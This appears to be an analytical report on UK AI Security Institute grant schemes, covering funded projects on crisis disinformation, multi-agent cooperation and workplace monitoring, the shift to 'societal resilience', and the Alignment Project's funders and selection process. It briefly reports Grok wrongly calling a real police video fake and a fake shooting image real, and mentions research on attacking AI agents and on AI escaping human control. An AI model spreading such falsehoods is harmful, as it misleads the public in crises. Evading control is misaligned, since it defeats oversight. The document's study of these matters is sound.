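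Her co-lead Nick Hawes, a roboticist, explained the purpose in Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. He said people increasingly ask AI for help with life-changing decisions, without any guarantee that the advice fits their values. He and Chang wanted to build AI that recognises hard choices and helps people work through them. This is arguably systemic, because over-reliance was one of the call's general problems and a program that leaves a hard choice to its user may reduce it. But the remedy is still a differently designed AI, and the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, improving "AI decision theory" so that systems make "safer and more aligned choices", sounds more like alignment research.

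Adel Bibi's project on operating-system agents is closer to the boundary between systemic safety and model safety. Such an agent uses a computer much as a person does, so it can send emails or make bank transfers. In his comments to the Oxford Robotics Institute, Bibi described new methods for evaluating these agents, a search for ways to attack them, and progress towards certifying and defending them. Certificates would be useful to the wider system, since a bank could refuse any agent without one. However, somebody has to test an agent before certifying it, and the FAQ gives the evaluation of harmful capabilities as an example of model safety, which the systemic scheme was meant to complement. Bibi also said that the grant would advance "this important line of research", which suggests that he saw it as support for a subject people were already studying.

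C3Infer passes the test more easily. Inference is the stage at which a trained model answers requests. A hospital may want a company's model to read its patients' notes without letting the company see them, while the company does not want the hospital to copy the model. Confidential computing usually deals with this by running the program in a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. This leaves the model unchanged, so the work counts as systems-focused. But the danger it addresses, theft of data or a model from an insecure computer, is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues meant by systemic safety in 2022 than to AISI's concern with the effects of AI on society.

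AISI seems to have applied its own definition of systemic safety loosely. This was probably sensible, since good proposals rarely fit a funder's definition exactly, but it meant that machine learning specialists could win systemic safety grants for research their colleagues would have called AI safety anyway.

### Disinformation in a crisis

At least two of the projects have published results. The first came from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, which studied how AI affects public information after a terrorist attack, a riot or a military strike. Stockwell (2025) named AISI's scheme as the funder in *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025* and told the board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, that the study would include the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran.

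*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) describes two ways AI can fill an information void, the gap that opens when people badly want information and reliable sources have little to give them. People can use AI tools to make convincing fake images and videos quickly and in large numbers. Others ask chatbots what has happened, and the chatbots sometimes repeat the falsehoods.

CETaS found that AI-enabled information threats accompanied at least 15 major crises worldwide between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. Two of the examples concern Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok wrongly said a Metropolitan Police video of a protest was fake, a claim that received two million views, as Newswav's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reported. It also said a fake image of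 the Bondi Beach shooting was real.

CETaS concluded that the government's existing crisis plans were inadequate for the speed and scale of such material. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reported its main recommendation, a response plan with clear rules for officials when someone uses AI to mislead the public during an emergency. CETaS also wanted the government to give schools, universities and the public guidance on checking facts. These proposals fit the call well because none requires retraining a model. Another suggestion was that chatbots show a warning while events are still unfolding, which would require a company to change its product, though not necessarily the model inside it.

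The count of 15 crises shows that AI material was present, but not that it made anyone riot. Two million views of a false claim may have had very little effect on what people did. Poland Insight's account also doesn't give the total number of major crises in those 18 months, so readers cannot tell whether 15 is most of them or a small share. These gaps matter less for the finding that Britain lacks a plan, since a government would want one even if AI had so far made only a few crises worse.

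CETaS had been more precise about elections. TechInformed reported on a CETaS study that found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, or about 17%. The study came out before the British general election of July 2024, so the researchers must have been working on it well before AISI opened its call in October, and very likely before the announcement in May. Carter reports in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* that, after the vote, CETaS counted only 16 confirmed cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the campaign, and found no evidence that AI had meaningfully changed the result.

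The grant therefore moved an existing team from studying elections to studying emergencies. This changed the work, because officials have hours to respond to an emergency but weeks during a campaign, and different people need a plan. But the researchers already studied AI disinformation, and they seem to have kept their own vocabulary. In *Riot Starter*, Stockwell writes about "information threats" and public safety. The submission to the Oversight Board mentions systemic AI safety only in the name of the grant programme that funded the project.

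### Hundreds of agents and a shared resource

Yali Du's project was about whether AI agents cooperate when many of them act for different people. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) probably reports the results. Du is a co-author, the paper addresses the same question, and its funding came through EPSRC, which administered the systemic grants.

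The paper gives a real example of the problem. Programs that collect training data for language models have competed to download material from small websites that host code, and their combined requests made some of the sites stop working. This could happen without any harmful intent, because each program was collecting material useful to its owner.

Willis and colleagues studied this with three simple games in which every agent either cooperates or looks after itself. In the public goods game, each agent has one unit that it can keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the agents, including those who kept their unit. In a group of four, everyone ends up with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But if three contribute and the fourth does not, the fourth gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5. Each agent therefore does better by keeping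 its unit, whatever the others do, even though all four would be better off if everyone contributed.

In the second game, players can pay to prevent a disaster. If at least half the group pays, everyone receives a benefit of 2, including those who paid nothing. If too few pay, the contributors have wasted their money. In the third, players draw on a common stock, such as a forest, that grows back fully as long as everyone takes a modest share. If everyone takes a double share in the same round, the stock falls to zero and never recovers.

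In earlier studies, a language model made a decision in every round, which is slow and expensive with large groups. Willis and colleagues instead asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short computer program, which played all 20 rounds. This made groups of up to 256 agents practical. It also let a developer read a strategy before anyone used it and reject a dangerous one. The agents could not talk to one another, and each could see only how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round.

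The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to be either collective or selfish, using four synonyms for each so that the result would not depend on a single word. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for every game, 9,216 in all.

They then tested the strategies in three ways. First, they recorded how each strategy responded to all 5,461 possible histories of a short four-player game. Gemini's collective and selfish strategies were the most alike in all three games, so telling Gemini to consider other people made less difference than it did for the other two models. Next, they mixed collective and selfish strategies from the same model in different proportions and measured how well the whole group did. The group results differed substantially between models.

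The last test simulated 512 users who could see how satisfied others were and tended to copy the model and instructions of those who did better. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up worse off.

The rules of the public goods game partly explain why group size matters. An agent that contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% of it in a group of 64. In small groups, some cooperators will also, by chance, play mostly with one another and do well, and other users may then copy them. The mix in a group of 64 is nearly always close to that of the whole population, so cooperators rarely have this advantage.

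Willis and colleagues say that the simulation shows where such pressures lead, not how quickly any real group of users would get there, so it should not be read as a forecast. They used cheap models with little time to reason, to control costs. Real platforms can also change the rules, for instance by limiting how much each agent may take. The agent identifiers that AISI suggested in its call would be another such change, because an agent that others can recognise has a reputation to lose. The simulation shows what may happen without these measures.

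Even this project is partly about the models themselves, not only the systems around them. The first two tests are for companies to run before they release a model, and a company that disliked the results would probably retrain the model. Only the third test is meant mainly for people who design the settings in which agents meet.

Willis, Du and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind had already studied whether systems of language-model agents would cooperate, in a 2025 conference paper that *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) cites. Given its publication date, the paper must have been largely complete by the time the grant began, although this does not show that the team had started before May 2024. The earlier study also had models write strategies and let the more successful ones spread, but it used small populations and two-player games. The later study added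 much larger groups, which is a real advance on the same line of research. Its abstract and introduction use game-theory terms such as "social dilemmas" and "emergent behaviour", and never the word "systemic".

### Trade unions and AI at work

Gina Neff's project, Work for AI Safety, starts from the idea that employees are often the first to see an AI system go wrong. A warehouse worker may notice that new scheduling software leaves too few people on a shift long before the managers or the software's maker do. According to *Claudine Tinsman*, Queen Mary University of London's profile of one of the researchers, the team is working with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, on ways for workplaces to monitor such risks. The team plans to turn this work into guidance for front-line staff.

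The research is participatory, so union leaders help design the monitoring as well as answer questions about it. They know which problems their members would report and which they would keep quiet about for fear of losing their jobs. But unions also bargain over how employers use technology, so a monitoring scheme designed with them may give more weight to job losses and surveillance than to problems such as rare technical failures. An employer who wanted to dismiss the results would probably cite this possible bias.

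Neff held a similar view before AISI's call. In a radio interview around the time of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, she argued that the summit's agenda left out what most people care about, including digital skills and how people work with powerful AI tools. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy published an account of the interview, which was commentary, not research. Given the timing, the call is unlikely to have given her the idea and, if anything, moved towards her position.

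The newcomer on this project is Tinsman, who joined after a doctorate in cyber security at Oxford. A one-year grant of £200,000 is roughly enough to employ one or two junior researchers, who are more likely than an established professor to change subject for a job. If the scheme did bring people into the field, many of them would be among the staff the 20 projects hired, but AISI's announcement lists only the project leads.

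## Did "systemic AI safety" become a recognised category?

Less than ten months after announcing the Systemic AI Safety Grants, AISI opened the Challenge Fund, which covered some of the same research under another heading. ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, an entry in a database of research funding, lists the priority areas as safeguards (measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests), control, alignment and societal resilience. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, paraphrasing AISI's guide for applicants, describes societal resilience as "building resilience into systems and infrastructure". That is close to the 2024 definition of systemic AI safety, so at first sight AISI seems to have renamed the subject.

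### From "systemic safety" to "societal resilience"

AISI used the word "resilience" from the start. In May 2024 the UK government said the systemic grants would "improve society's resilience" to the risks of AI, and the AI Safety Institute invited proposals on how to increase "societal preparedness and resilience". AISI later put the word in the title of its announcement of the 20 winners, and the second scheme used it as a heading.

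AISI does not appear to have explained the change. Its renaming in February 2025 gave it a political reason to avoid the word "safety", but this can't be the whole explanation, because under its new name it still listed "safe and secure AI solutions" among the aims of the Challenge Fund. "Systemic" may have been the more awkward word, since the EU's AI Act had recently given "systemic risk" a different legal meaning.

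The new heading also appears in AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published by June 2025, which lists six domains of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. AISI defines societal resilience as risks that will emerge as advanced AI comes into wide use and interacts with "economic and societal structures", and calls it "a new research activity for 2025". AISI had just awarded 20 grants on the subject, so it probably meant that the research was new for its own staff, since in 2024 it had paid outsiders to do the work.

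*Navigating the uncharted*, a post AISI published while the Challenge Fund was open, gives more detail. AISI had set up a Societal Resilience Team to monitor how people use advanced AI and to advise the government on the risks. The team chose four priorities: critical overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. The table compares these priorities and the research agenda with what AISI had asked for in 2024.

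| Topic | 2024 systemic call | Societal resilience, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on AI | One of five general problems, together with under-reliance | A priority; under-reliance no longer mentioned |
| Interacting AI agents | Identifiers, activity logs, tests for collusion | Mainly instability in markets and communications |
| Monitoring | Incident reports, simulations, stress tests | The team's main task, through data on use, interviews and field observation |
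| Insurance and the pricing of AI risk | One of five general problems | Not mentioned |
| Jobs, education, health, law | Four of ten sectors | Of wider interest, but not priorities |
| Emergency services and transport | Two of ten sectors | Included only as part of critical infrastructure |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Not mentioned | A priority |
| Scams and other fraud | Not mentioned, apart from misconduct in financial markets | A priority |

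Most of the 2024 subjects therefore remained in some form. The largest omission was insurance, which was also the general problem that none of the 20 project titles mentioned. AISI may have concluded that too few researchers wanted to work on it, or may have had no staff who wanted to.

The order of work also changed. In 2024 AISI wanted remedies as well as studies of the problem. Under the research agenda, the team will first collect evidence and then identify remedies "once we have an empirical understanding of these risks". This is sensible for a government office that knows little about how many people use AI in hospitals or power stations, but the 2024 call would have better suited an engineer with a promising way to shut down a malfunctioning group of agents.

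### What happened to the boundary

In 2024 AISI distinguished systemic AI safety from other research by excluding changes to the AI model. It did not apply this rule to societal resilience. The new societal resilience team planned to test remedies ranging "from technical safeguards to policy interventions". Its methods include capability elicitation, a standard part of model testing that uses skilled prompting or further training to find the most a model can do.

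Emotional dependence illustrates the difference. Some companion chatbots encourage lonely users to keep talking to them. A school could teach teenagers about this, and a regulator could require age checks, but the most direct remedy is for the company to retrain the chatbot. The 2024 call excluded this kind of fine-tuning, whereas a team studying societal resilience can consider all three remedies, and AISI seems to have managed well without the old rule.

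AISI also divided parts of the old subject among other teams. In its 2024 launch post, the AI Safety Institute described the vulnerability of critical infrastructure to cyberattack as a systemic safety problem. The research agenda places the work of making systems harder to attack under the cyber misuse team and manipulation of the public under the human influence team. The autonomous systems team, which studies how AI might escape human control, uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson helped to develop for tracing accidents to failures of control. AISI had earlier cited her engineering tradition as a basis for research on hospitals and power grids, but this team applies it to dangers that the 2024 call had mostly set aside.

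"Systemic AI safety" lasted at AISI as the name of a grant programme, but not as a way of organising research. A later version of AISI's grants page, reproduced by the grant search service Granted AI, still lists the Systemic AI Safety Grants and describes their aim as "societal resilience to widespread AI deployment". AISI has made more use of the newer heading, "societal resilience". In March 2026 it used the heading for *How are AI Agents used?*, a study of 177,000 software tools through which agents act, and in May it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes "societal resilience research". The agent study is close to what the 2024 call had requested under monitoring, so AISI was still studying some of the original questions two years later.

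### Did AISI narrow its remit?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, criticises AISI's 2025 renaming as a retreat. It describes a mandate that moved from broad AI safety towards national security within 15 months, and concludes that the new name "removed civil society concerns from scope". As a result, people affected by AI had fewer ways to challenge what AISI was doing. The paper also notes that no law created the institute, so ministers could change its purpose without a vote in Parliament.

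Peter Kyle and other ministers gave an assurance of continuity when the institute was renamed. Three weeks later, the UK government weakened that assurance by presenting the Challenge Fund as part of AISI's "renewed security focus". GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* interprets the new name more favourably, as a focus on larger risks, including cyberattacks, and on strengthening resilience to them.

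The critics have a good case on bias. The 2024 call, set out in *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), mentions AI reinforcing social biases in the emergency services. Its questions include whether biased transport systems affect who can reach public services and how existing "power dynamics" shape people's reliance on AI. None of these questions appears in AISI's 2025 descriptions of societal resilience, as one would expect after Kyle excluded bias from the institute's focus.

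The broader claim that civil society's concerns fell outside the scope altogether is too strong. AISI still names self-harm among young people who use chatbots, the effects of AI on schools, and changes in the labour market. Charities and unions worry about all of these, and the Challenge Fund accepted applications from non-profit organisations in any country. Companies had more reason to complain, because some businesses had received systemic grants, but the new fund was for academic institutions and non-profits. However, the paper's point about challenge only partly depends on which topics AISI lists. A charity with a £200,000 grant can study what AISI considers important, but the grant doesn't entitle it to a response from AISI when it thinks AISI has chosen the wrong subject.

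The paper also notes that Britain has no effective system for reporting AI incidents. Incident reporting was one of the first topics AISI asked about in 2024, and Carl Macrae won a grant to work on it. The 2025 descriptions of societal resilience do not mention it. If the work stops when his grant ends, that would be better evidence than the change of name that the remit has narrowed.

### What other people mean by "systemic"

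AISI's own later use of the term matters less if other people adopted it. It is hard to find researchers without a grant who use "systemic AI safety" in AISI's sense, or who organise a workshop or research group around it. This is weaker evidence than a full search of papers and job advertisements would provide, and small groups are easy to miss. Many people do, however, work on similar questions under other names.

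"Systemic risk" is the most important of these, mainly because European law uses it. Nexa Center's *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* announces a talk by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from AI. His team selected 86 of 1,781 scholarly works and derived from them 13 categories of systemic risk, ranging from environmental damage and structural discrimination to loss of control of AI. The team then asked 76 experts about 27 ways of reducing the risks.

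That literature is large enough to organise a review around, and "systemic AI safety" does not seem to have one that large. But the reviewers used the EU's definition as a starting point to decide which papers were about systemic risk, and the papers themselves may not use the phrase. The reviewers' meaning is also much wider than AISI's, because it includes loss of control, which many researchers would try to solve by changing the model.

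The two meanings differ most when researchers try to measure the risk. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a "Systemic Risk Index" based on evaluation results, as evidence for the code of practice that accompanies the EU law. In 2024, AISI saw systemic safety as a complement to the established work of testing models.

A German research project comes closer to AISI's interests. Germany's federal research ministry funds "Systemic and Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence", which looks for action that politicians, researchers and companies could take against risks to society. A report from the project, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), covers AI systems that affect one another, a subject that was among AISI's five general problems. A second public funder is therefore paying for similar work under a heading that includes "systemic".

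The German ministry probably chose the heading "systemic and existential risks" before AISI announced its scheme in May 2024. German federal grant numbers normally include the year of the application or award, and this one, 16IS23075, points to 2023. The wording also suggests that the heading did not come from AISI, because it joins gradual damage to society with the possibility that AI could end humanity. AISI's two-to-five-year horizon was meant to exclude most of the second question.

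### The older names

Researchers in the two traditions that AISI cited have mostly kept their own vocabulary. Roel Dobbe, whose work was AISI's main reference for safety engineering, has a group at Delft University of Technology called the Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, the lab studies public services, energy and healthcare, which were all among AISI's ten sectors. In March 2025, five months after AISI invited such researchers to join a field called systemic AI safety, the group still called its approach system safety.

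Some of the closest matches in subject come from computer security. *SoK* (2026) surveys how advanced AI changes the risks to critical infrastructure. It describes how a local error can spread from one system to others, and notes that many services may depend on the same model or cloud provider. Its recommendations include limiting what AI may do without a person's approval, keeping a manual alternative ready, and making sure organisations can respond when the AI is wrong. Any of these would have fitted AISI's call. The survey calls the subject "system-level security".

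"Sociotechnical AI safety" has some of the signs of a community that AISI had hoped to create. In May 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar led a four-day retreat with that name at a coastal campus of the Australian National University. According to MINT Lab's *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus*, established scholars and early-career researchers met there to define terms, present new work and plan collaborations. They used "AI safety" to mean reducing severe risks from advanced AI, especially highly autonomous systems. This definition puts more emphasis on the AI itself than AISI's did, so "sociotechnical AI safety" is not simply another name for systemic AI safety.

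AISI had itself used the older word when it told applicants, in its *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), that the scheme would fund "sociotechnical research". Two of the 20 winning titles contain "sociotechnical", with or without a hyphen, and only one, Macrae's, contains "systemic AI safety".

Counting the papers that used the exact phrase before and after May 2024 would not settle how far it spread. The later total would combine grantees' papers with everyone else's, and the count would miss the infrastructure survey. A search for the shorter "systemic safety" would also find papers that took the term from Hendrycks and colleagues.

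### The success of "societal resilience"

AISI's newer heading, societal resilience, received the strongest outside recognition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised that May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition had divided research into assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The new edition "elevated" societal resilience to a fourth division, which covers research on preparing society for failures and misuse.

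Its three subsections cover monitoring of the AI ecosystem, incident response and resilience, and "infrastructure and institutions for AI agents". AISI's 2024 document has close equivalents for all three, including a general problem called "Building infrastructure for AI agents". Several of the detailed priorities also match, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, helping defenders repair software faster, and making agents identifiable so that others can trace their actions. The consensus is about technical research, so it gives much less space to AISI's questions about teaching methods or retraining workers.

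It is unclear whether the Singapore group took these problems from AISI. AISI's 2024 call had set out similar ones two years earlier, and Kat Lyness of AISI was one of the group's contributors. But Alan Chan was also a contributor, and the group could have got the idea of agent identifiers directly from him. AISI had cited his paper on making AI agents visible in its call. Dan Hendrycks, who had helped to popularise the term "systemic safety", contributed too, but the group chose a different name.

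Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues also give reasons that have little to do with any funding call. Incidents of misuse had risen sharply, and they estimated that openly downloadable models were only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Once anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, misuse is difficult to prevent at the source, so governments need to limit the damage. AISI recognised the strength of this argument early, but by 2026 a group writing about research priorities would have found it hard to miss.

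The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for governments, is less useful as a test of outside opinion because the British government commissioned it and the 2026 edition lists nine AISI staff in its secretariat. AI Governance Tracker's short summary of that edition mentions "resilience-building measures" among its subjects. If the report's headings resemble AISI's, that may only show that some of the same people worked on both.

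### A shared name, or the same work under older ones?

There was a good argument for a shared name in 2024, because work on the subject was scattered. Of the eight works cited in AISI's launch post, three have "sociotechnical" in their titles, one has "system safety" and another has "societal adaptation". The other three concern harms from agents, risk assessment and ways of testing a model. None of the eight titles includes "systemic". A specialist in accidents and a specialist in AI policy could easily have missed each other's work, and a common heading would have helped them find it.

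For one round of applications, AISI's "systemic AI safety" heading brought proposals from union researchers, telecoms engineers and the workplace safety regulator to the same panel. These groups would otherwise have had little reason to notice one another.

But AISI used the name for only one round of 12-month grants, and switched to another before most of the projects had produced anything. A second phase would have given researchers a reason to keep describing their work as systemic AI safety. Without one, Dobbe's group had little to gain by giving up "system safety", the name of a decades-old engineering discipline. Researchers who wanted to influence European regulators had more reason to write about "systemic risk".

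On this evidence, "systemic AI safety" did not become a recognised category. Much of the work would probably have gone on under its older names without the call, since some of the people doing it had started before the call and kept those names afterwards. The strongest objection is that this conclusion gives too much weight to the name. If societal resilience is the same subject, AISI identified the category two years before an international group adopted it, and changed only the name.

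I think this is partly right, because the overlap in monitoring, agents and infrastructure is too large to dismiss. But the newer heading, societal resilience, does not yet have a stable meaning either. AISI makes emotional dependence on chatbots one of its four priorities for societal resilience. The Singapore group classes most of its work on chatbots that harm vulnerable users as testing and design. It classes only the monitoring of those users and the reporting of incidents as resilience.

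## Who paid for the Alignment Project, and how were its projects chosen?

The British government paid for the Systemic AI Safety Grants itself. For the Alignment Project, AISI found 15 partners, including four companies that build or sell advanced AI. The partners' contributions made a much bigger fund possible, but AI developers are now helping to pay for research into whether their own products can be trusted.

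### The partners

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and nine partners. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers invited others to contribute grants, computing or venture capital. Six more partners had joined by 20 February 2026, when UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million, for a total of £27 million.

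| Partner | Kind | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Public | Founder | No figure found |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Public body and charity | July 2025 | CAN$1m (about £550,000) |
| UK Research and Innovation | Public | July 2025 | No figure found |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Public | July 2025 | No figure found |
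| Australian AI Safety Institute | Public | February 2026 | No figure found |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Company | July 2025 | Up to £5m in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | Company | July 2025 | Computing; no figure found |
| OpenAI | Company | February 2026 | US$7.5m (about £5.6m) |
| Microsoft | Company | February 2026 | No figure found |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy | July 2025 | No figure found |
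| Halcyon Futures | Philanthropy | July 2025 | No figure found |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropy | February 2026 | No figure found |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropy | February 2026 | Helps to administer OpenAI's grant; no figure found |
| Safe AI Fund | Investor | July 2025 | No figure found |
| Sympatico Ventures | Investor | February 2026 | No figure found |

The Government of Canada (2025) announced the amount of Canada's contribution. Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that both Anthropic and AWS would provide computing. The head of the Safe AI Fund is a former president of Y Combinator, the American start-up investor, according to *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

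The known contributions come to about £11 million. AISI and 11 other partners gave the remaining £16 million or so, well over half the fund, in unknown proportions. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the total. If the £27 million includes the AWS credits, and AWS provides all of them, OpenAI and AWS together gave nearly two-fifths. Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. Companies may therefore have supplied half the fund, but nobody outside it can check.

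Some of the partners' money went directly to projects instead of into a shared account for AISI to spend. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four Canadian projects that CIFAR funds under its own research programme, at CAN$165,000 each for one year. Three of the four project leaders already held CIFAR research chairs. CIFAR may extend the grants for a second year, but extending all four would bring the total to CAN$1.32 million, more than Canada promised.

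Other partners could also set their own conditions. The AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but six to 24 months for Alignment Project grants in general. Only some partners would consider applications from companies. Companies could receive investment in exchange for equity, while universities and non-profits received ordinary grants. At least some partners used the Alignment Project as a shared way to find projects, which they then paid for themselves.

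### £27 million or £30 million?

In February 2026 DSIT wrote that over £27 million was "now available". By August, the AI Security Institute was saying that it and its partners had awarded the same sum in the first round. These statements are hard to reconcile with the second round that DSIT had promised for that summer, because awarding the full sum in the first round would leave no money for a second.

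One explanation is that the £27 million was always for the first round, and AISI hoped to raise more for the second. The other is that AISI had kept some money back and later spent it on first-round projects. The first seems more likely to me, mainly because OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* stated that the company's money would increase the number of projects "in the current round".

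*Resolution (fka Sequent)*, a post introducing a research organisation that members of AISI's alignment team helped to found, gives a third figure, referring to "the £30m Alignment Project". This may be rounded up from £27.9 million, the sum of the Canadian government's more precise launch total of £15.9 million and the later £12 million. A late contribution could also explain the difference.

The average of £450,000 per project assumes that the partners had committed all £27 million and that this total includes computing credits and investments as well as cash. If £5 million of it was AWS credits, the average without them was about £367,000. With a total of £30 million instead of £27 million, the average would be £500,000.

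These averages don't describe a typical grant very well. CIFAR's four grants were worth about £90,000 each for the first year, a fifth of the average, although the researchers also received computing and expert support. The published range went up to £1 million, and AISI said its partners might pay more, so a few large awards could have raised the average well above what most teams received.

### From 800 applications to 60 awards

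Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, which let AISI reject weak or unsuitable ideas before anyone wrote a full proposal. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, they had up to 500 words to explain the problem and their approach, another 500 for what they would produce and when, and 200 for the budget. They also had to choose the research area that their proposal mostly addressed. Because everyone had to pick one, the choice is poor evidence that researchers thought of their work in terms of these areas.

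More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI first checked that applicants were eligible. It then passed the forms to its research sponsors, the specialists who would later help the shortlisted teams. The sponsors assessed each idea on five criteria:

- relevance to the fund's aims
- feasibility
- innovation
- actionability, meaning clear results that somebody could use
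- the ability of the team to deliver

The deadline was 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September. If it kept to this timetable, the sponsors had five working days to read up to a million words. That is enough time to spot proposals unrelated to alignment, but much less suitable for judging an unfamiliar idea from a discipline that no sponsor knows well, and AISI wanted such ideas among the proposals. Applicants rejected at this stage received no individual feedback.

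The 101 shortlisted teams had until 15 October to write a full proposal with a sponsor's help. Expert reviewers then assessed the proposals in depth, and a moderation board considered them. AISI had planned to tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November. It did not announce the 60 awards, across eight countries, until 20 February, though some winners may have heard earlier. The delay also gave AISI time to bring in the six new partners, but that may not have been the reason for it.

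| Stage | Alignment Project | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800 | Over 300 |
| Shortlist | 101 (at most 13%) | 82 (at most 27%) |
| Awards | 60 | 20 |
| Success rate from shortlist | 59% | 24% |
| Overall success rate | At most 7.5% | Under 7% |

The overall odds of a grant were similar in the two schemes, but the alignment call rejected most unsuccessful applicants much earlier. About 700 of its roughly 740 unsuccessful applications failed at the first stage, where AISI's own specialists judged a short form. Teams shortlisted in September had a better than even chance of a grant, and only 41 of them missed out. The independent reviewers therefore had less influence on the portfolio than their place at the end of the process suggests.

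The extra £12 million probably improved those odds. At £450,000 each, the launch money would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist. This is a rough estimate, because AISI could also have funded the same 60 projects with smaller grants.

### Could newcomers apply?

AISI welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment, but several of its rules suited established researchers better. Its clarification document said that career changers were less likely to be approved without evidence of having delivered work "in the field". Grants could not be spent on training, because AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already. PhD students could work on projects but could lead them only if their university employed them.

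AISI also wanted projects to start about two weeks after the grant agreement. At a webinar, one applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit. AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their plans and would not lose a grant for that reason alone. Even so, a professor with two researchers already on staff could promise results sooner than one who still had to hire them. Grants were paid monthly in arrears, so a small non-profit might also have needed savings to pay its staff until the money arrived.

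Under these rules, an economist or a mathematician who had never worked on AI could still apply by pointing to a strong record in their own discipline. Individual researchers without a university or charity behind them could ask AISI to match them with one. But the rules favoured people who could use skills they already had over those who needed six months to learn the subject first.

### The research sponsor

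The most useful part of the process for a newcomer was probably the sponsor, who could explain which problems alignment researchers had already tried, suggest a better method, point out risks and help with the budget. AISI also offered a final check before the applicant submitted the full proposal. After the award, monitoring would typically include a monthly call with the sponsor. On its home page, the fund also offered grantees an expert to "bounce ideas off".

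This help can also change what a researcher works on. Suppose an economist wants to study how a company can motivate a manager whose work it cannot easily check. Her sponsor suggests replacing the manager with an AI model that knows more than the person supervising it. The new version is more relevant to alignment and may be a better project, but it is also closer to the sponsor's interests. The economist has a strong reason to accept the change, because the sponsor knows what the funders want and she doesn't.

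Even if no sponsor insisted on changes, sensible suggestions across 101 proposals could make the portfolio much more like AISI's existing research than the original applications were. Four weeks is long enough to rewrite the research question as well as the budget, although the clarification document said that the work typically took three weeks.

AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to prevent what it called "advocacy bias", the temptation to support a proposal because one has helped to write it. This was a sensible precaution against favouritism, but it did not limit the sponsors' influence on the proposals' subject matter, because they had worked on the proposals before the panel saw them.

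It is unknown whether sponsors changed many projects. AISI should be able to find out by comparing the versions each shortlisted team submitted in September and October. If most of the changes concerned budgets and timetables, there is little to worry about. If game theorists replaced their question with one from AISI's agenda, then AISI would have created some of the fund's apparent agreement about what matters in alignment. That would also be evidence that the scheme changed people's research, which is one of the things AISI hoped for.

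### AI companies as funders

AI companies that fund alignment research could influence which questions researchers ask, which proposals win, or what grantees publish. A carmaker that pays for road safety research, for example, may prefer studies of seat belts to studies of whether its cars are too fast, even if it never asks anyone to change a result. Researchers may also become cautious about what they study or publish without any pressure, if they hope for another grant, free use of a company's models or a job there.

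OpenAI said it wanted research outside its control because companies have an advantage in work that needs their newest models and huge amounts of computing, but not in every kind of alignment research. It argued that outside teams could test different assumptions and explore ideas that did not fit any company's plans, which would matter most if the companies' current methods stopped working. This is a good argument for independent research and for making sure it really is independent.

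OpenAI wrote that its funding did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and that the extra projects had already been vetted. The dates support this, because full applications closed four months before OpenAI's contribution became public, so applicants are unlikely to have written their proposals to please the company. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

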